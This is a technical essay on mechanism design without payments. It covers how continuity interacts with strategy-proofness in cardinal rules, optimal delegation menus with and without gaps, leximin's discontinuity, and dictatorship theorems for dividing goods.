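In *Continuity and incentive compatibility in cardinal mechanisms* (2020; working paper 2016), Ehlers and colleagues ask how much information about strength of preference a rule without payments can use. They allow any collection of strict rankings, such as all of them or only the single-peaked ones, and every positive utility function that represents each ranking. They assume that people judge lotteries by expected utility.

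Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant does not change how it ranks lotteries. Ehlers and colleagues call a rule vNM-ordinal, after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, if such changes never affect the outcome. They call it strongly ordinal if the outcome depends only on how people rank the alternatives themselves. A vNM-ordinal rule can therefore respond to θ unless it is strongly ordinal.

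Strategy-proofness alone makes a rule almost vNM-ordinal. The rule must give each person a favourite lottery from their option set. If there is only one favourite, the person gets the same lottery under any utilities that rank lotteries the same way. The scale of the utilities can matter only if several lotteries tie for favourite.

For example, suppose Ana can bring about two lotteries over a, b and c, with probabilities (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) and (0, 3/4, 1/4). If her θ is 1/2, she finds them equally good, and the rule may select the second if a's utility exceeds c's by more than 1, and the first otherwise. Reports of (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0) then lead to different lotteries, and nobody can gain by lying.

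Ehlers and colleagues prove that such ties are rare. Let U(v) be the expected utility that a person with utilities v gets by telling the truth. For any fixed lottery, expected utility is linear in v. U(v) is the maximum of these linear functions over the lotteries in the option set, so U is convex.

Because U is convex, it is differentiable at almost every point. At those points, its slope with respect to an alternative's utility equals the probability of that alternative. If we multiply v by a positive number and add a constant, U changes in the same way and its slopes stay the same. The probabilities therefore stay the same, except possibly on a set of reports with zero volume.

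Cone continuity removes these exceptions. It requires the outcome to vary continuously with one person's utilities while that person's ranking and everyone else's reports stay fixed. Any exceptional report v is the limit of a sequence of unexceptional ones, and doubling every report in the sequence gives a new sequence that converges to 2v. Each unexceptional report leads to the same lottery as its double, so by cone continuity v and 2v do too. Every strategy-proof and cone-continuous rule for a single person is therefore vNM-ordinal.

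### A continuous rule that uses strength

Such a rule can still respond to θ. The rule in the example that separated continuity from uniform continuity selects a with probability 1/2 − θ²/4 and b with probability θ/2. Suppose Ana can choose any probability q of b up to 1/2, and then gets a with probability 1/2 − q². Her expected utility is 1/2 − q² + θq, which is highest at q = θ/2. The rule gives her these probabilities when she reports θ truthfully, so she has no reason to lie about it.

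This works only if her ranking is known. If her θ is 0.2, for example, she would do better by claiming to prefer b slightly to a. A rule that works for all rankings can let Ana pick her favourite from a disc of lotteries centred on equal chances. If the disc has radius 0.4, she gets a, b and c with probabilities of about 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12 when her θ is 0.2, and 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01 when it is 0.8. The disc has no flat sides, so her favourite is unique and varies continuously with her utilities unless she is indifferent among all three alternatives.

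### Shrinking utilities towards zero

Uniform cone continuity excludes both rules. It requires uniform continuity across all the utilities that represent the same ranking, however small they are. Ehlers and colleagues prove that every strategy-proof rule with this property is strongly ordinal.

If we divide the reports (1, 0.2, 0) and (1, 0.8, 0) by the same number, neither lottery changes, because the rule is vNM-ordinal. By making that number large, we can bring the reports as close together as we like. Under uniform continuity, the two lotteries must then differ by less than any positive amount, so they are the same.

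A rule that responds only to rankings, such as "select Ana's favourite alternative", satisfies uniform cone continuity because it is constant within each ranking.

Conditions other than continuity can have a similar effect. Ehlers and colleagues cite results from 1998 and 2007 for the case where people may have any ranking. If a vNM-ordinal rule is strategy-proof and unanimous and meets some further conditions, it must be a random dictatorship, which draws one person by lottery and selects that person's favourite. This result does not apply to the disc rule because that rule is not unanimous.

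### Many people, and incentives on average

These theorems concern one person's report, but they extend to votes, in which everybody gets the same lottery. If two profiles contain the same rankings, we can move from one to the other by changing one person's utilities at a time, and the outcome never changes. When people get separate shares, the same argument needs non-bossiness, because otherwise a change in Ana's utilities might leave her own share unchanged but affect Ben's.

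The theorem also has a version for Bayesian incentive compatibility, which requires only that truth-telling be best on average, given a person's beliefs about the others. This version applies the continuity conditions to a person's average chance of each alternative. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2014), in *Continuous Cardinal Incentive Compatible Mechanisms are Ordinal*, prove that under cone continuity these average chances do not depend on the scale of the person's utilities, and that under uniform cone continuity they depend only on the person's ranking. This version does not need non-bossiness because it does not cover how a person affects others.

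They say the result holds for any beliefs, even if people's utilities are correlated. However, their definition evaluates a lie using the beliefs of someone for whom the lie would be true. This matches the usual definition only if people's beliefs about others do not depend on their own utilities.

The result can fail under the usual definition. Suppose Ana's confidence about Ben's report depends on how high her stakes are. A rule could raise her chance of a and lower her chance of c the better her report predicts his. With a suitable scoring formula, she would tell the truth, but her average chance of a would depend on her confidence, and therefore on her stakes.

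Ehlers and colleagues apply the theorem to the utilitarian rule, which selects the alternative with the highest total utility. When the others' reports are fixed, the rule's choice jumps where two totals cross, so the rule is not cone-continuous, although they say it is in the 2014 version. Averaging over the others' reports can smooth out the jumps, but the average chances still depend on scale, because doubling Ana's utilities gives her more weight. In the 2016 version, they conclude that the rule is not Bayesian incentive compatible under mild conditions. This also holds if the rule gives people different weights, unless one person has all the weight.

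Some rules that use strength of preference do give the right incentives on average. In *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules* (2017), Kim considers alternatives that look equally promising before people learn their preferences, and constructs an incentive-compatible cardinal rule with higher total welfare than any ordinal rule. With three alternatives, Kim's rule is closely related to a scoring rule of Roger Myerson's in which voters give their favourite 1 point and their least favourite 0, and choose between two possible scores for the other. Voters with a high θ choose the higher score. Under such a rule, a voter's chances jump at the θ where they switch scores, so the rule is not cone-continuous. Requiring continuity here would therefore reduce welfare.

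### Is closeness near zero the right test?

Heo and Manjunath object to uniform cone continuity because, without normalisation, all the utilities that express a ranking can shrink towards zero. They say that a uniformly continuous rule must be constant once the utilities are small enough, and that strategy-proofness extends this to larger utilities. The first step is slightly overstated, since uniform continuity only requires the lotteries to approach a single limit near zero. The rule is constant only because strategy-proofness also makes the scale of the utilities irrelevant. But Heo and Manjunath are right that the theorem depends on tiny utilities.

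The risk of errors in Ana's report is a weak reason for such a strong requirement there. The reports (0.001, 0.0002, 0) and (0.001, 0.0008, 0) are close as numbers, but in the first Ana prefers a coin toss between a and c to getting b, and in the second she prefers b. If only preferences matter, these reports are not close. If the numbers are amounts in euros, Ana loses at most a tenth of a cent from any mistake. The requirement makes more sense as protection for other people, because a tiny change in Ana's report could alter a lottery in which Ben has a lot at stake.

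The theorem also depends on how we normalise utilities. If an agent's ranking of three alternatives is known, and we set the utility of the best to 1 and the worst to 0, the agent reports only θ, the utility of the middle alternative. A rule can then choose the best alternative with probability 1/2 − θ²/4, the middle one with probability θ/2, and the worst one otherwise. This rule is strategy-proof and uses strength of preference. It is also uniformly continuous, because no probability changes by more than half the change in θ.

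### Three people and three objects

Heo and Manjunath propose a milder condition for assigning objects by lottery. They normalise each person's utilities to sum to one, and require only that the allocation vary continuously with one person's normalised utilities while everyone else's reports stay fixed. They do not require uniform continuity, which would again force the rule to ignore θ, because normalised utilities can still flatten towards (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) without changing the person's ranking of lotteries.

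They also exclude ties, where every efficient rule is discontinuous. Suppose Ana values a at 1/k and b at 0, while Ben values b at 1/k and a at 0. An efficient rule gives a to Ana and b to Ben. If their values are reversed, it gives b to Ana and a to Ben. As k grows, both profiles converge to total indifference, but the allocations stay different.

They prove that, with three people and three objects, every efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy rule that meets the milder condition is ordinal. Such a rule cannot, as the artificial market does, give Ana b for certain when her θ is 0.8 but treat her differently when it is 0.2. It is still unknown whether the result holds for larger groups.

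A rule can use strength of preference if it doesn't have to be efficient. Suppose Ana picks her favourite lottery from the disc, and Ben and Chloe share the remaining chances equally. This rule uses Ana's θ and meets every condition except efficiency. It is inefficient because Ana always has some chance of her worst object, which she could sometimes trade with Ben for a chance of something she likes better.

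One step in the proof resembles Ju's argument about dividing apples and bread. Suppose Ana and Ben both rank a above b above c and have the same θ. Ana has some chance of a and some of c, and Ben has some chance of b. If Ana's θ rises slightly, continuity implies that these chances stay positive. Ben would trade a little of his chance of b for a mixture of a and c that he finds equally good, and Ana now strictly prefers b to that mixture. The trade would make Ana better off without hurting Ben, which contradicts efficiency.

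Ana's lottery can therefore combine b with a or c, but not both. Everyone with her ranking compares lotteries over the same two objects the same way, so her θ does not affect the choice between them. The rest of the proof deals with other combinations of rankings and lotteries.

One rule that meets the conditions gives Ana her favourite object, Ben his favourite of the other two, and Chloe the last. No rule that meets them can treat identical people equally. If it did, three people with the same utilities would each get every object with probability 1/3. Since the rule is ordinal, it would also give them these probabilities when their θ's are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, even though another allocation would make everyone better off. Zhou had already shown in 1990, without assuming continuity, that efficiency, strategy-proofness and symmetry are incompatible in this problem.

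Heo and Manjunath extend the theorem to people who do not maximise expected utility, as long as they prefer any lottery that shifts probability towards objects they rank higher. If such a person got a different lottery from the one their ranking determines, either they would gain by lying about their preferences, or some expected-utility maximiser with the same ranking would gain by imitating them.

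### Continuity as a result of truthfulness

So far, continuity has been an assumption, but *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?*, by Dimitris Fotakis, Christos Tzamos and Emmanouil Zampetakis, derives it from truthfulness. In their model, a mechanism without payments can check whether a few selected people told the truth and ignore the reports of those who lied.

A mechanism that cannot check what people report can make little use of strength of preference. Suppose there are m outcomes and m people, each of whom values a different outcome. The mechanism chooses at least one outcome with probability at most 1/m. If the person who wants that outcome starts to value it a million times more, its probability cannot rise, because otherwise that person would have had a reason to exaggerate before. In the worst case, a truthful mechanism therefore does no better than choosing an outcome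 at random.

Fotakis and colleagues study mechanisms that can check people's reported utilities. They prove that if a scale-invariant rule depends only on the total utility of each outcome and has a jump where all totals are positive, any truthful mechanism based on it must sometimes check a number of people proportional to the size of the group. This is because, near a jump, each of many people with tiny utilities can change the outcome.

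Suppose that a slight exaggeration by any one agent raises the probability of the outcome that agent prefers from 1/2 to 1. The mechanism must then check each agent with probability at least 1/2, even if a liar who is caught gets nothing.

A truthful mechanism that checks only a small fraction of a large group must use a continuous rule. Fotakis and colleagues prove that if such a mechanism always selects one of the outcomes and is scale-invariant, its rule must also be constant. This result is stronger than the observation that a scale-invariant rule is constant if it is continuous at zero, because it requires continuity only where all totals are positive.

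Their exponential mechanism avoids this result by giving up scale invariance. It selects each outcome with probability proportional to e^(w/α), where w is the outcome's total utility and α is a constant. If α is 1 and two outcomes have totals of 10 and 9, it selects the first with probability 0.73. If everyone's utilities double, that probability rises to 0.88. When all utilities are zero, both outcomes are equally likely, and the probabilities vary continuously everywhere. The mechanism is truthful. When everyone is honest, it checks at most ten people on average with the original utilities and at most 20 with the doubled ones.

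### Dividing by the range

Scale invariance can also apply to each person separately. If multiplying Chloe's utilities by any positive number never changes the outcome, they can be shrunk toward zero without changing it. If the rule is also continuous where her utilities are all zero, the outcome must be the same as if she were totally indifferent, so she has no influence. Any rule that ignores the scale of her utilities but responds to her preferences must therefore jump when she becomes totally indifferent.

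Range normalisation, for example, subtracts a person's lowest utility from all their utilities and divides the results by the difference between the highest and the lowest. If Chloe values a trip to the lake at 0 and a trip to the museum at e, her normalised utilities are (0, 1) for every positive e and (1, 0) for every negative e. At e = 0 the formula divides zero by zero, and no value chosen there would make the normalised utilities continuous.

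In 1999 Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens characterised the rule that ranks alternatives by the sum of these normalised utilities, and called it relative utilitarianism. A totally indifferent person counts as zero for every alternative and so does not affect the ranking. This defines the rule at e = 0 but does not remove the jump. If Ana wants to go to the lake and Ben to the museum, each trip has a normalised total of 1 without Chloe. If Chloe prefers either trip by one cent, that trip's total rises to 2, even if Ana and Ben each have 100 euros' worth of enjoyment at stake.

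We can remove the jump in the totals by dividing each person's utilities by their range or by a minimum such as ten euros, whichever is larger. Chloe's preference of one cent then adds 0.001 to the museum's total instead of 1. But the rule now requires everyone's utilities in a common unit, and it gives Chloe a reason to exaggerate. Relative utilitarianism gives her no such reason when there are two alternatives, because it is then the same as majority voting. With three or more, people can manipulate it too, for example by understating how much they like a close rival to their favourite.

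## When is a rule with jumps the better or more natural one?

A gap in someone's option set makes the outcome jump, and a person who delegates a decision may leave such a gap on purpose. Suppose a city lets a bus operator decide how many buses to run, and only the operator knows how many passengers to expect. The operator's ideal number, t, lies between 0 and 1, measured in hundreds of buses, and the city always wants 0.1 more (ten buses). The city cannot pay for the extra buses, but it can restrict the operator's choice, for instance by setting a minimum.

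Bengt Holmström introduced this problem, known as delegation, in the 1970s. The city is the principal, the operator is the agent, and the difference of 0.1 between their ideals is the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and its ideal. Only the agent reports anything, so a strategy-proof rule amounts to a menu from which the agent picks the option closest to its ideal.

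### Flat, ideal or jump

In 1991 Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano described every rule without lotteries under which the agent tells the truth. Martimort and Semenov's *Continuity in Mechanism Design without Transfers* (2006) gives a short proof for squared losses. Let q(t) be the decision when the agent reports t, and take two ideal decisions, s and t, with s below t. An agent with ideal s likes q(s) at least as much as q(t), and an agent with ideal t likes q(t) at least as much as q(s). Writing both conditions as inequalities between squared losses and adding them gives (t − s)(q(t) − q(s)) ≥ 0, so the decision never falls as the ideal rises.

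Because q never falls, it has a slope q′(t) at almost every t. If the agent changes the report slightly from t, half the squared loss changes at the rate (q(t) − t)·q′(t). This rate must be zero, since otherwise a small lie up or down would reduce the agent's loss. So at each such t, either q′(t) = 0 and the decision does not respond to the report, or q(t) = t and the agent gets what they want.

The remaining possibility is a jump. It must occur at the midpoint x of the two decisions, where the agent is indifferent between them. The rule must be flat on both sides of the jump, because agents with ideals close to x do not get their ideal decision.

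The menu {0.3, 0.7} gives a rule with a jump at 0.5. The operator runs 0.3 if its ideal is below 0.5 and 0.7 if it is above. A continuous rule has at most one stretch where the agent gets their ideal, so it sets a floor and a ceiling and lets the agent choose freely in between. Such a rule is the one-person case of the medians with phantom reports.

### What closing a gap does

Suppose the operator's ideal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and consider ideals between 0.3 and 0.7. Under the menu {0.3, 0.7}, an operator with an ideal from 0.3 to 0.5 runs 0.3 while the city wants 0.4 to 0.6, so the city's average squared loss is 0.043. An operator with an ideal from 0.5 to 0.7 runs 0.7 while the city wants 0.6 to 0.8, so the average loss is 0.003. The average over both groups is 0.023. If the city adds every number between 0.3 and 0.7 to the menu, the operator runs its ideal and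 the city's loss falls to 0.1² = 0.01.

Closing the gap raises the decisions of agents below the midpoint, which the principal likes, and lowers those of agents above it, which hurts the principal if it goes too far. To compare the effects, Martimort and Semenov shrink the gap gradually from both ends. Let b be the bias, let F(t) be the probability that the ideal is at most t, and let the gap run from x − Δ to x + Δ. Shrinking it helps the principal if

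b·[2F(x) − F(x − Δ) − F(x + Δ)] − ∫ₓ₋Δˣ F(y) dy + ∫ₓˣ⁺Δ F(y) dy > 0.

The term in square brackets is the probability of an ideal just below x minus the probability of one just above it. The two integrals measure the benefit of matching decisions more closely to ideals. Their difference is never negative, because F never falls.

For very small gaps, the sign of the expression depends on f(x) − b·f′(x), where f is the density of ideals and f′ its slope. Martimort and Semenov prove that the best rule is continuous if f(t) − b·f′(t) ≥ 0 at almost every t. The expression and its first derivative with respect to Δ are both zero at Δ = 0, and its second derivative is the sum of f − b·f′ at the two ends of the gap. Under the condition, the expression is therefore never negative, so any jump can be smoothed out without making the principal worse off.

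The condition limits how steeply the density may rise. With a bias of 0.1, the density can at most double every 0.07, and a smaller bias allows a steeper rise. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) likewise shows that the best menu is an interval when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

The uniform density satisfies the condition because its slope is zero. The best rule then sets a floor but no ceiling, because the city wants more buses than the operator does. If the floor is c, operators with ideals below c run c buses, while the city wants c/2 + 0.1 from them on average. The best floor makes these equal, so c = 0.2. The city's average loss is then 0.0087, compared with 0.01 if the operator may choose freely, 0.033 under the menu {0.3, 0.7}, and 0.083 if the city fixes the number at 0.6. Once the bias reaches 0.5, the city does best to fix the number regardless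 of what the operator knows.

### When most agents are above the gap

Now suppose the density is proportional to e^(20t), so high ideals are far more common than low ones. Its slope is 20 times its height, so f − 0.1·f′ equals −f, and the condition fails everywhere. Martimort and Semenov's expression becomes a positive number times (1/20 − b). When the bias b is 0.1, this product is negative for every gap, so closing a gap always hurts the city.

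For the menu {0.3, 0.7}, ideals between 0.5 and 0.7 are about 55 times as likely as ideals between 0.3 and 0.5, so most operators affected by the gap run 0.7 when they would prefer less. The city's average loss from ideals between 0.3 and 0.7 is about 0.0057 with the gap and 0.01 without it.

However, the best rule for this density does not jump. The city does even better if it removes the lower option. The operators who would choose that option have ideals that are on average less than 0.05 below the midpoint, so the city's ideal for them is on average above the midpoint, and the city prefers the higher option for the group as a whole. The same is true of any menu with a lower option to remove, so the best rule fixes the number at about 1.05, the operators' average ideal plus 0.1, which gives the city a loss of 0.0025. This rule is constant and therefore continuous, so Martimort and Semenov's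 condition is sufficient for a continuous optimum but not necessary.

A jump is better than any continuous rule if ideals fall into two separate groups. Suppose half of them are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 and half between 0.8 and 1, with a negligible number in between. The menu {0.2, 1} gives each group the average number of buses the city wants from it, and the city's loss is about 0.0033. A continuous rule can push the second group above its ideals only with a floor above 0.8, which would force the first group above 0.8 too. The best continuous rule is a floor at 0.2, with a loss of about 0.0067, twice as much.

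*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) shows, in a related problem, that a dip in the density can make a menu with a gap optimal. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) gives sufficient conditions for the best menu to be two intervals with a gap between them.

### Other reasons to leave a gap

The bias can vary with the state. Suppose the city's ideal ranges evenly from 0 to 1 depending on demand, while a cautious operator's ideal ranges only from 0.4 to 0.6. If the operator chooses freely, the city's average loss is 0.053. No continuous rule does better, because floors and ceilings can only narrow the range further. With the menu {0.25, 0.75}, the operator chooses 0.25 when demand is below average and 0.75 when it is above, and the city's average loss falls to 0.021. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) reports that Melumad and Shibano proved a two-option menu is optimal when the bias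 is sufficiently sensitive to the state.

A gap in the menu can also encourage an agent to gather information. Dezső Szalay studied this in 2005 for an agent who shares the principal's preferences but must exert effort to learn the state. If the state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent who learns nothing chooses 0.5 and has an expected loss of 0.083. If the menu excludes everything between 0.4 and 0.6, that loss rises to 0.093, while an informed agent's loss rises only from zero to 0.0007. The gap therefore makes information more valuable, but the principal gets a worse decision whenever the agent fails to learn the state.

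Ball and Gao show that a small bias can reduce this cost. Suppose the agent wants 0.1 more than the principal, so that without information the agent would choose 0.6 and the principal 0.5. If the menu excludes everything between 0.5 and 0.7, an uninformed agent is indifferent between the two. Ball and Gao assume that the agent then picks 0.5, so the gap hurts the agent but gives the principal the uninformed decision she wants. For a range of information costs, the principal is better off with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one. Ball and Gao prove that the best menu has a gap around the agent's uninformed favourite when the bias is small enough. They assume a density that would make an interval optimal if the agent already knew the state, so the gap is due only to the need to gather information.

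Jumps can also arise because the principal cannot commit to a rule. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, the agent sends a message and the principal then chooses the action it thinks best. The agent can convey only which of a few ranges the state falls into. With uniform ideals and a bias of 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two messages. The operator reveals whether its ideal is below or above 0.7, and the city responds with 0.45 or 0.95. An operator whose ideal is 0.7 is indifferent between the two responses, as an agent is at any jump. The city's loss is 0.031, more than three times its loss under the floor of 0.2. The city would like to promise the continuous rule, but once it learned the operator's ideal, it would want to run more buses than promised.

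### Preparing for the worst case

The condition f − b·f′ ≥ 0 is useful only if the principal knows how likely each state is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who doesn't know this and therefore minimises her largest expected loss over all states. The state ranges from 0 to 1, and the agent wants more than the principal does.

If the principal must choose one menu, she should either let the agent choose freely or fix the decision at 0.5. Her worst-case loss is b² under the first policy, where b is the agent's bias, and 0.25 under the second. Any menu to which the agent responds exposes her to the full bias in some state. Both policies are continuous, and they are equally good when b = 0.5.

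The principal can do better by drawing the menu at random. He and colleagues prove that every optimal random menu contains the same default decision, which is about 0.41 when the bias is 0.5, and excludes everything between that decision and about 0.59. Some of the menus also contain an interval above the gap, with random endpoints. Her largest expected loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.17.

The gap is necessary because of the lowest state, 0, where the principal wants 0 and the agent wants 0.5. The principal tolerates 0.41 there, but the agent would take any option between 0.41 and 0.59 instead, because it would be closer to 0.5. In higher states the agent wants more and will cross the gap. Each menu that offers the higher interval makes the decision jump, but the floor of that interval is random, so the average decision and its variance change continuously with the state. He and colleagues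 suggest that such hurdles could help explain why firms' investment tends to be either very low or fairly high.

### Assuming continuity and proving it

Martimort and Semenov observe that several authors assumed continuous rules in delegation problems. David Baron did so in 2000 when comparing legislatures that can use payments with legislatures that cannot, and Martimort and Semenov did so in another paper, on legislatures with several committees. Assuming continuity makes these problems much easier to solve, because the principal then chooses only a floor and a ceiling. The assumption does not increase the principal's loss if f − b·f′ ≥ 0, but it doubles the city's loss in the example with two groups of ideals.

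Moulin's theorem about medians doesn't justify assuming continuity either. It rules out gaps because it allows asymmetric preferences, under which someone may prefer the farther of two options. With squared losses, everyone prefers the nearer option, so the menu {0.3, 0.7} is strategy-proof. Martimort and Semenov conclude that Moulin's broad domain "eliminates discontinuous mechanisms of interest".

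In some problems, however, the optimal rule is continuous even when continuity is not required. *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review* (Liu, 2026) considers a funder who supports a project in two periods and sees a good or bad review in between, with better projects more likely to get a good one. The recipient knows the project's quality and always wants more money, while the funder wants to match the money to the quality. If quality θ is uniform between 0 and 1 and equals the probability of a good review, the best rule pays 0.4 + 0.2θ at first, then 0.8 − 0.2θ after a good review or 0.4 − 0.2θ after a bad one. A recipient who exaggerates the project's quality gains in the first period exactly what they lose in the second, so they have no reason to lie.

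Liu's main model includes only continuous rules, but the proof that an optimal rule exists starts with a larger class that includes rules with jumps. Let U(y) be the total money that a truthful recipient expects if the probability of a good review is y. Truthfulness makes U convex, and the slope of U is the difference between the payments after a good and a bad review. A jump in the payments therefore produces a kink in U, where the slope changes abruptly.

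Suppose the slope of U jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 at some y. Liu replaces a short piece of U around this kink with a straight line, whose slope is about 0.4. The funder's loss includes a term proportional to the squared slope, because funding that depends on the review varies more. The average squared slope over the piece falls from (0.04 + 0.36)/2 = 0.20 to 0.16. The replacement also changes how much money recipients expect, but only slightly and only for a few of them. If the piece has length ε, the reduction in loss is proportional to ε and the possible harm to ε². For small enough ε, the reduction is larger, so a rule with a jump cannot be optimal.

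The argument works for every continuous, positive density of project quality. But in the bus example, the benefit and the harm from closing a small gap shrink at the same rate, so the density determines which is larger.

### The worst-off first

Some principles of fairness, such as leximin, also produce jumps. Leximin ranks distributions of welfare by comparing their worst-off people first. If these are equally well off, it compares the second worst-off, and so on. Moulin (2017), in *One-dimensional mechanism design*, credits Amartya Sen with introducing it in 1970 to carry out John Rawls's egalitarian programme.

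Leximin ranks (1 + 1/n, 2) above (1, 5) for every n, because the worst-off person has more in the first distribution. As n grows, the first distribution converges to (1, 2). The worst-off person has 1 in both (1, 2) and (1, 5), so the ranking depends on the better-off person, and leximin ranks (1, 5) higher. Leximin is therefore not continuous, because continuity requires that if every distribution in a convergent sequence is at least as good as a given distribution, the limit is too, and likewise for "at most as good as".

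No continuous ranking can give absolute priority to the worst-off and also count it as better when one person gains and nobody loses. A ranking with absolute priority prefers (1 + 1/n, 2) to (1, 5) for every n, so continuity requires (1, 2) to be at least as good as (1, 5). But only the second person's welfare differs, and it is higher in (1, 5). Maximin, which considers only the worst-off person, is continuous and gives that person absolute priority, but it is indifferent between (1, 2) and (1, 5).

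Theorems about welfare that assume continuity therefore exclude leximin from the start, whatever its merits. Gérard Debreu proved one such theorem in 1960. Suppose a ranking of distributions among at least three people is continuous, always counts a gain for one person as an improvement if nobody else loses, and does not depend on people whose welfare is the same in both distributions being compared. The ranking must then order distributions by the sum of an increasing function of each person's welfare. If the ranking also treats everyone alike, the function is the same for all. Leximin meets every condition except continuity, and no such sum represents it.

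No numerical scale of any kind represents leximin. For every level t of the worse-off person, (t, t + 2) would need a higher number than (t, t + 1), which leaves an interval between the two numbers. Intervals for different levels of t could not overlap, because any increase in t takes priority over gains to the better-off person. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more possible levels of t than there are fractions.

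A continuous sum can come close to leximin. Suppose the worst-off person has welfare 1. If we add up −1/u, where u is a person's welfare, that person has to gain about 0.43 to justify reducing the other person's welfare from 5 to 2. If we add up −1/u¹⁰, a gain of about 0.0001 is enough. Like the steep thermostat rule, this ranking is continuous but very sensitive to small errors near the point where it switches.

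The complaint against leximin's jump is that a tiny difference can matter too much. Leximin chooses (1, 5) over (1, 2), but if an official records the worst-off person's welfare in the second distribution as 1.001 instead of 1, leximin chooses the second. Continuity does not resolve the underlying objection that a negligible benefit to one person should not outweigh a large loss to another. Maximin is continuous, and it also accepts that loss for any gain to the worst-off, however small.

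The reversal can be defended as a consequence of absolute priority for the worst-off. The worst-off person's claim comes first as long as that person can gain, and the other person's welfare decides only when they can't. Someone who holds this view has no reason to accept continuity as a neutral technical condition, because continuity would require them either to ignore the better-off person or to let large gains to that person outweigh small gains to the worst-off. Moulin notes that this approach is sometimes called practical egalitarianism, because it guarantees efficiency while deviating as little as possible from equal welfare.

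A rule based on leximin may still be continuous. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe must share twelve hours of work, and their ideal amounts are 2, 5 and 8 hours. Moulin's rule starts from an equal split of four hours each and applies leximin to how far each person moves from there towards their ideal, which gives them 2, 5 and 5 hours. If Ana's ideal rises to 2.1, the allocation changes only to 2.1, 4.95 and 4.95. A fixed-priority rule, which serves people in a set order, is continuous here too. If Chloe chooses first and Ben second, they get 8 and 4 hours and Ana gets none.

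Moulin proves that both kinds of rule are continuous whenever finitely many linear constraints define the feasible allocations, as they do here. With curved constraints, his rule can jump. In his example, the feasible allocations for three people form a cone with its tip at (1, 1, 2), and everyone starts from zero. If their ideals are 1, 1 and 2, each person gets their ideal. If the first two ideals fall to 0.99995 and 0.99, the third person still wants 2 but gets only 1. The allocation (0.99, 0.99, 1.99) is also feasible and would lower the first person's share by less than 0.01. Leximin ranks it lower because it compares the second-smallest gains, 0.99995 and 0.99, before comparing the third person's.

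## Which theorems need continuity, and which hold without it?

When a theorem that assumes continuity leaves only unattractive rules, we can test whether continuity is responsible by dropping it. Continuity is essential if some discontinuous rule has all the other properties, replaceable if the conclusion holds only with another condition in its place, and redundant if the conclusion holds with nothing in its place. For the division of apples and bread, the answer depends on the number of people and on how strongly the rule must discourage lying.

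### Two people

Ju proved that an efficient and continuous rule gives everything to one person whenever everyone has the same linear preference. The theorem needs continuity, because the Walrasian rule from equal division is efficient and envy-free but not continuous. The same rule shows that Ju's result about veto-proof rules also needs continuity. It never leaves anyone with nothing, so it is veto-proof, but it is not dictatorial.

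Zhou (1990), in *Inefficiency of Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms in Pure Exchange Economies*, proved, without assuming continuity, that every efficient and strategy-proof rule for two people is dictatorial. Schummer (1997), in *Strategy-proofness versus efficiency on restricted domains*, showed that this remains true when preferences are restricted to homothetic, strictly convex ones, or to linear ones.

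For linear preferences over two goods, a short argument is enough. Suppose Ana values apples more than Ben does. Efficiency puts her bundle on the bottom or right edge of the square of possible divisions, and each bundle along these edges from (0, 0) to (1, 1) contains more than the one before. If two of Ana's reports above Ben's value led to different bundles, she would always submit the one that gives her more, so all such reports must give her the same bundle. The same is true of Ben's reports below Ana's value. We can get from any profile in which Ana's value is higher to any other by changing one report at a time, so she gets the same bundle, X, at all of them. By the same reasoning, she gets a single bundle, Y, whenever her value is lower than Ben's.

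Ben's value may be lower or higher than Ana's true value. In one case she gets X and could get Y by lying, and in the other she gets Y and could get X by lying. Since she must not gain by lying, she must find X and Y equally good, whatever her value of apples is. Two different bundles can be equally good for at most one value, so X and Y are the same bundle. It lies on both pairs of edges, so it is either nothing or everything. If Ana and Ben have the same value, the person who gets everything at the other profiles could still get it by slightly misreporting their value, so they must get it here too.

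In Ju's proof, continuity puts the bundle on both pairs of edges. Here strategy-proofness does the same, and nothing has to converge.

The two-person result also holds without continuity in more specialised settings. *Strategy-proofness versus efficiency in exchange economies* (Ju, 2000) covers people who trade consumption at different dates and people who share risks. *Strategy-proofness and Pareto-efficiency in quasi-linear exchange economies* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2014) proves it for a class of quasi-linear preferences, in which one good adds to utility at a constant rate.

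### Deriving continuity

If preferences are strictly convex, efficiency and strategy-proofness alone make part of the rule continuous. In *Note on social choice allocation in exchange economies with many agents*, Momi (2011) proves this for smooth, homothetic preferences when everyone except one person has the same preference.

Suppose Ana is that person, and that her preference gradually approaches some limit while her bundles approach x. Let y be the bundle she gets at the limit itself. Before the limit, she likes each bundle she gets at least as much as y, so at the limit she likes x at least as much as y. She cannot like x more, because she could then do better than y by reporting a preference close to her own and getting a bundle close to x. So she is indifferent between them. Both bundles belong to efficient divisions. Because the others have identical preferences, they act like one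 person, and the efficient divisions between them and Ana form a curve along which Ana's welfare always rises. Since she finds x and y equally good, they must be the same point on that curve.

Momi then shows that Ana's report cannot affect the welfare that the others would get from their combined bundle. When her preference changes slightly, her bundle moves, to a first approximation, along her indifference curve, because otherwise she could gain from a small lie. Efficiency makes the others' indifference curve tangent to hers, so their welfare does not change either.

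With two people, dictatorship now follows quickly. We can measure a person's welfare by the fraction of the total stock that they find as good as their bundle. Suppose Ana gets the fraction a of everything when she and Ben both have the preference R, and the fraction b when they both have another preference S, under which apples matter more. Suppose also that a is neither 0 nor 1.

If Ana has S and Ben has R, Ben's welfare is still 1 − a, because Ana's report does not affect it. For the same reason, Ana's welfare is b. They could divide the stock in the proportions a and 1 − a and then both gain by trading, so efficiency requires b to be greater than a. If Ana has R and Ben has S, her welfare is a and his is 1 − b. They could divide the stock in the proportions b and 1 − b, so efficiency requires a to be at least b. This contradiction means that Ana must get nothing or everything when their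 preferences coincide. The argument uses continuity, which follows from the other conditions.

### Three or more people

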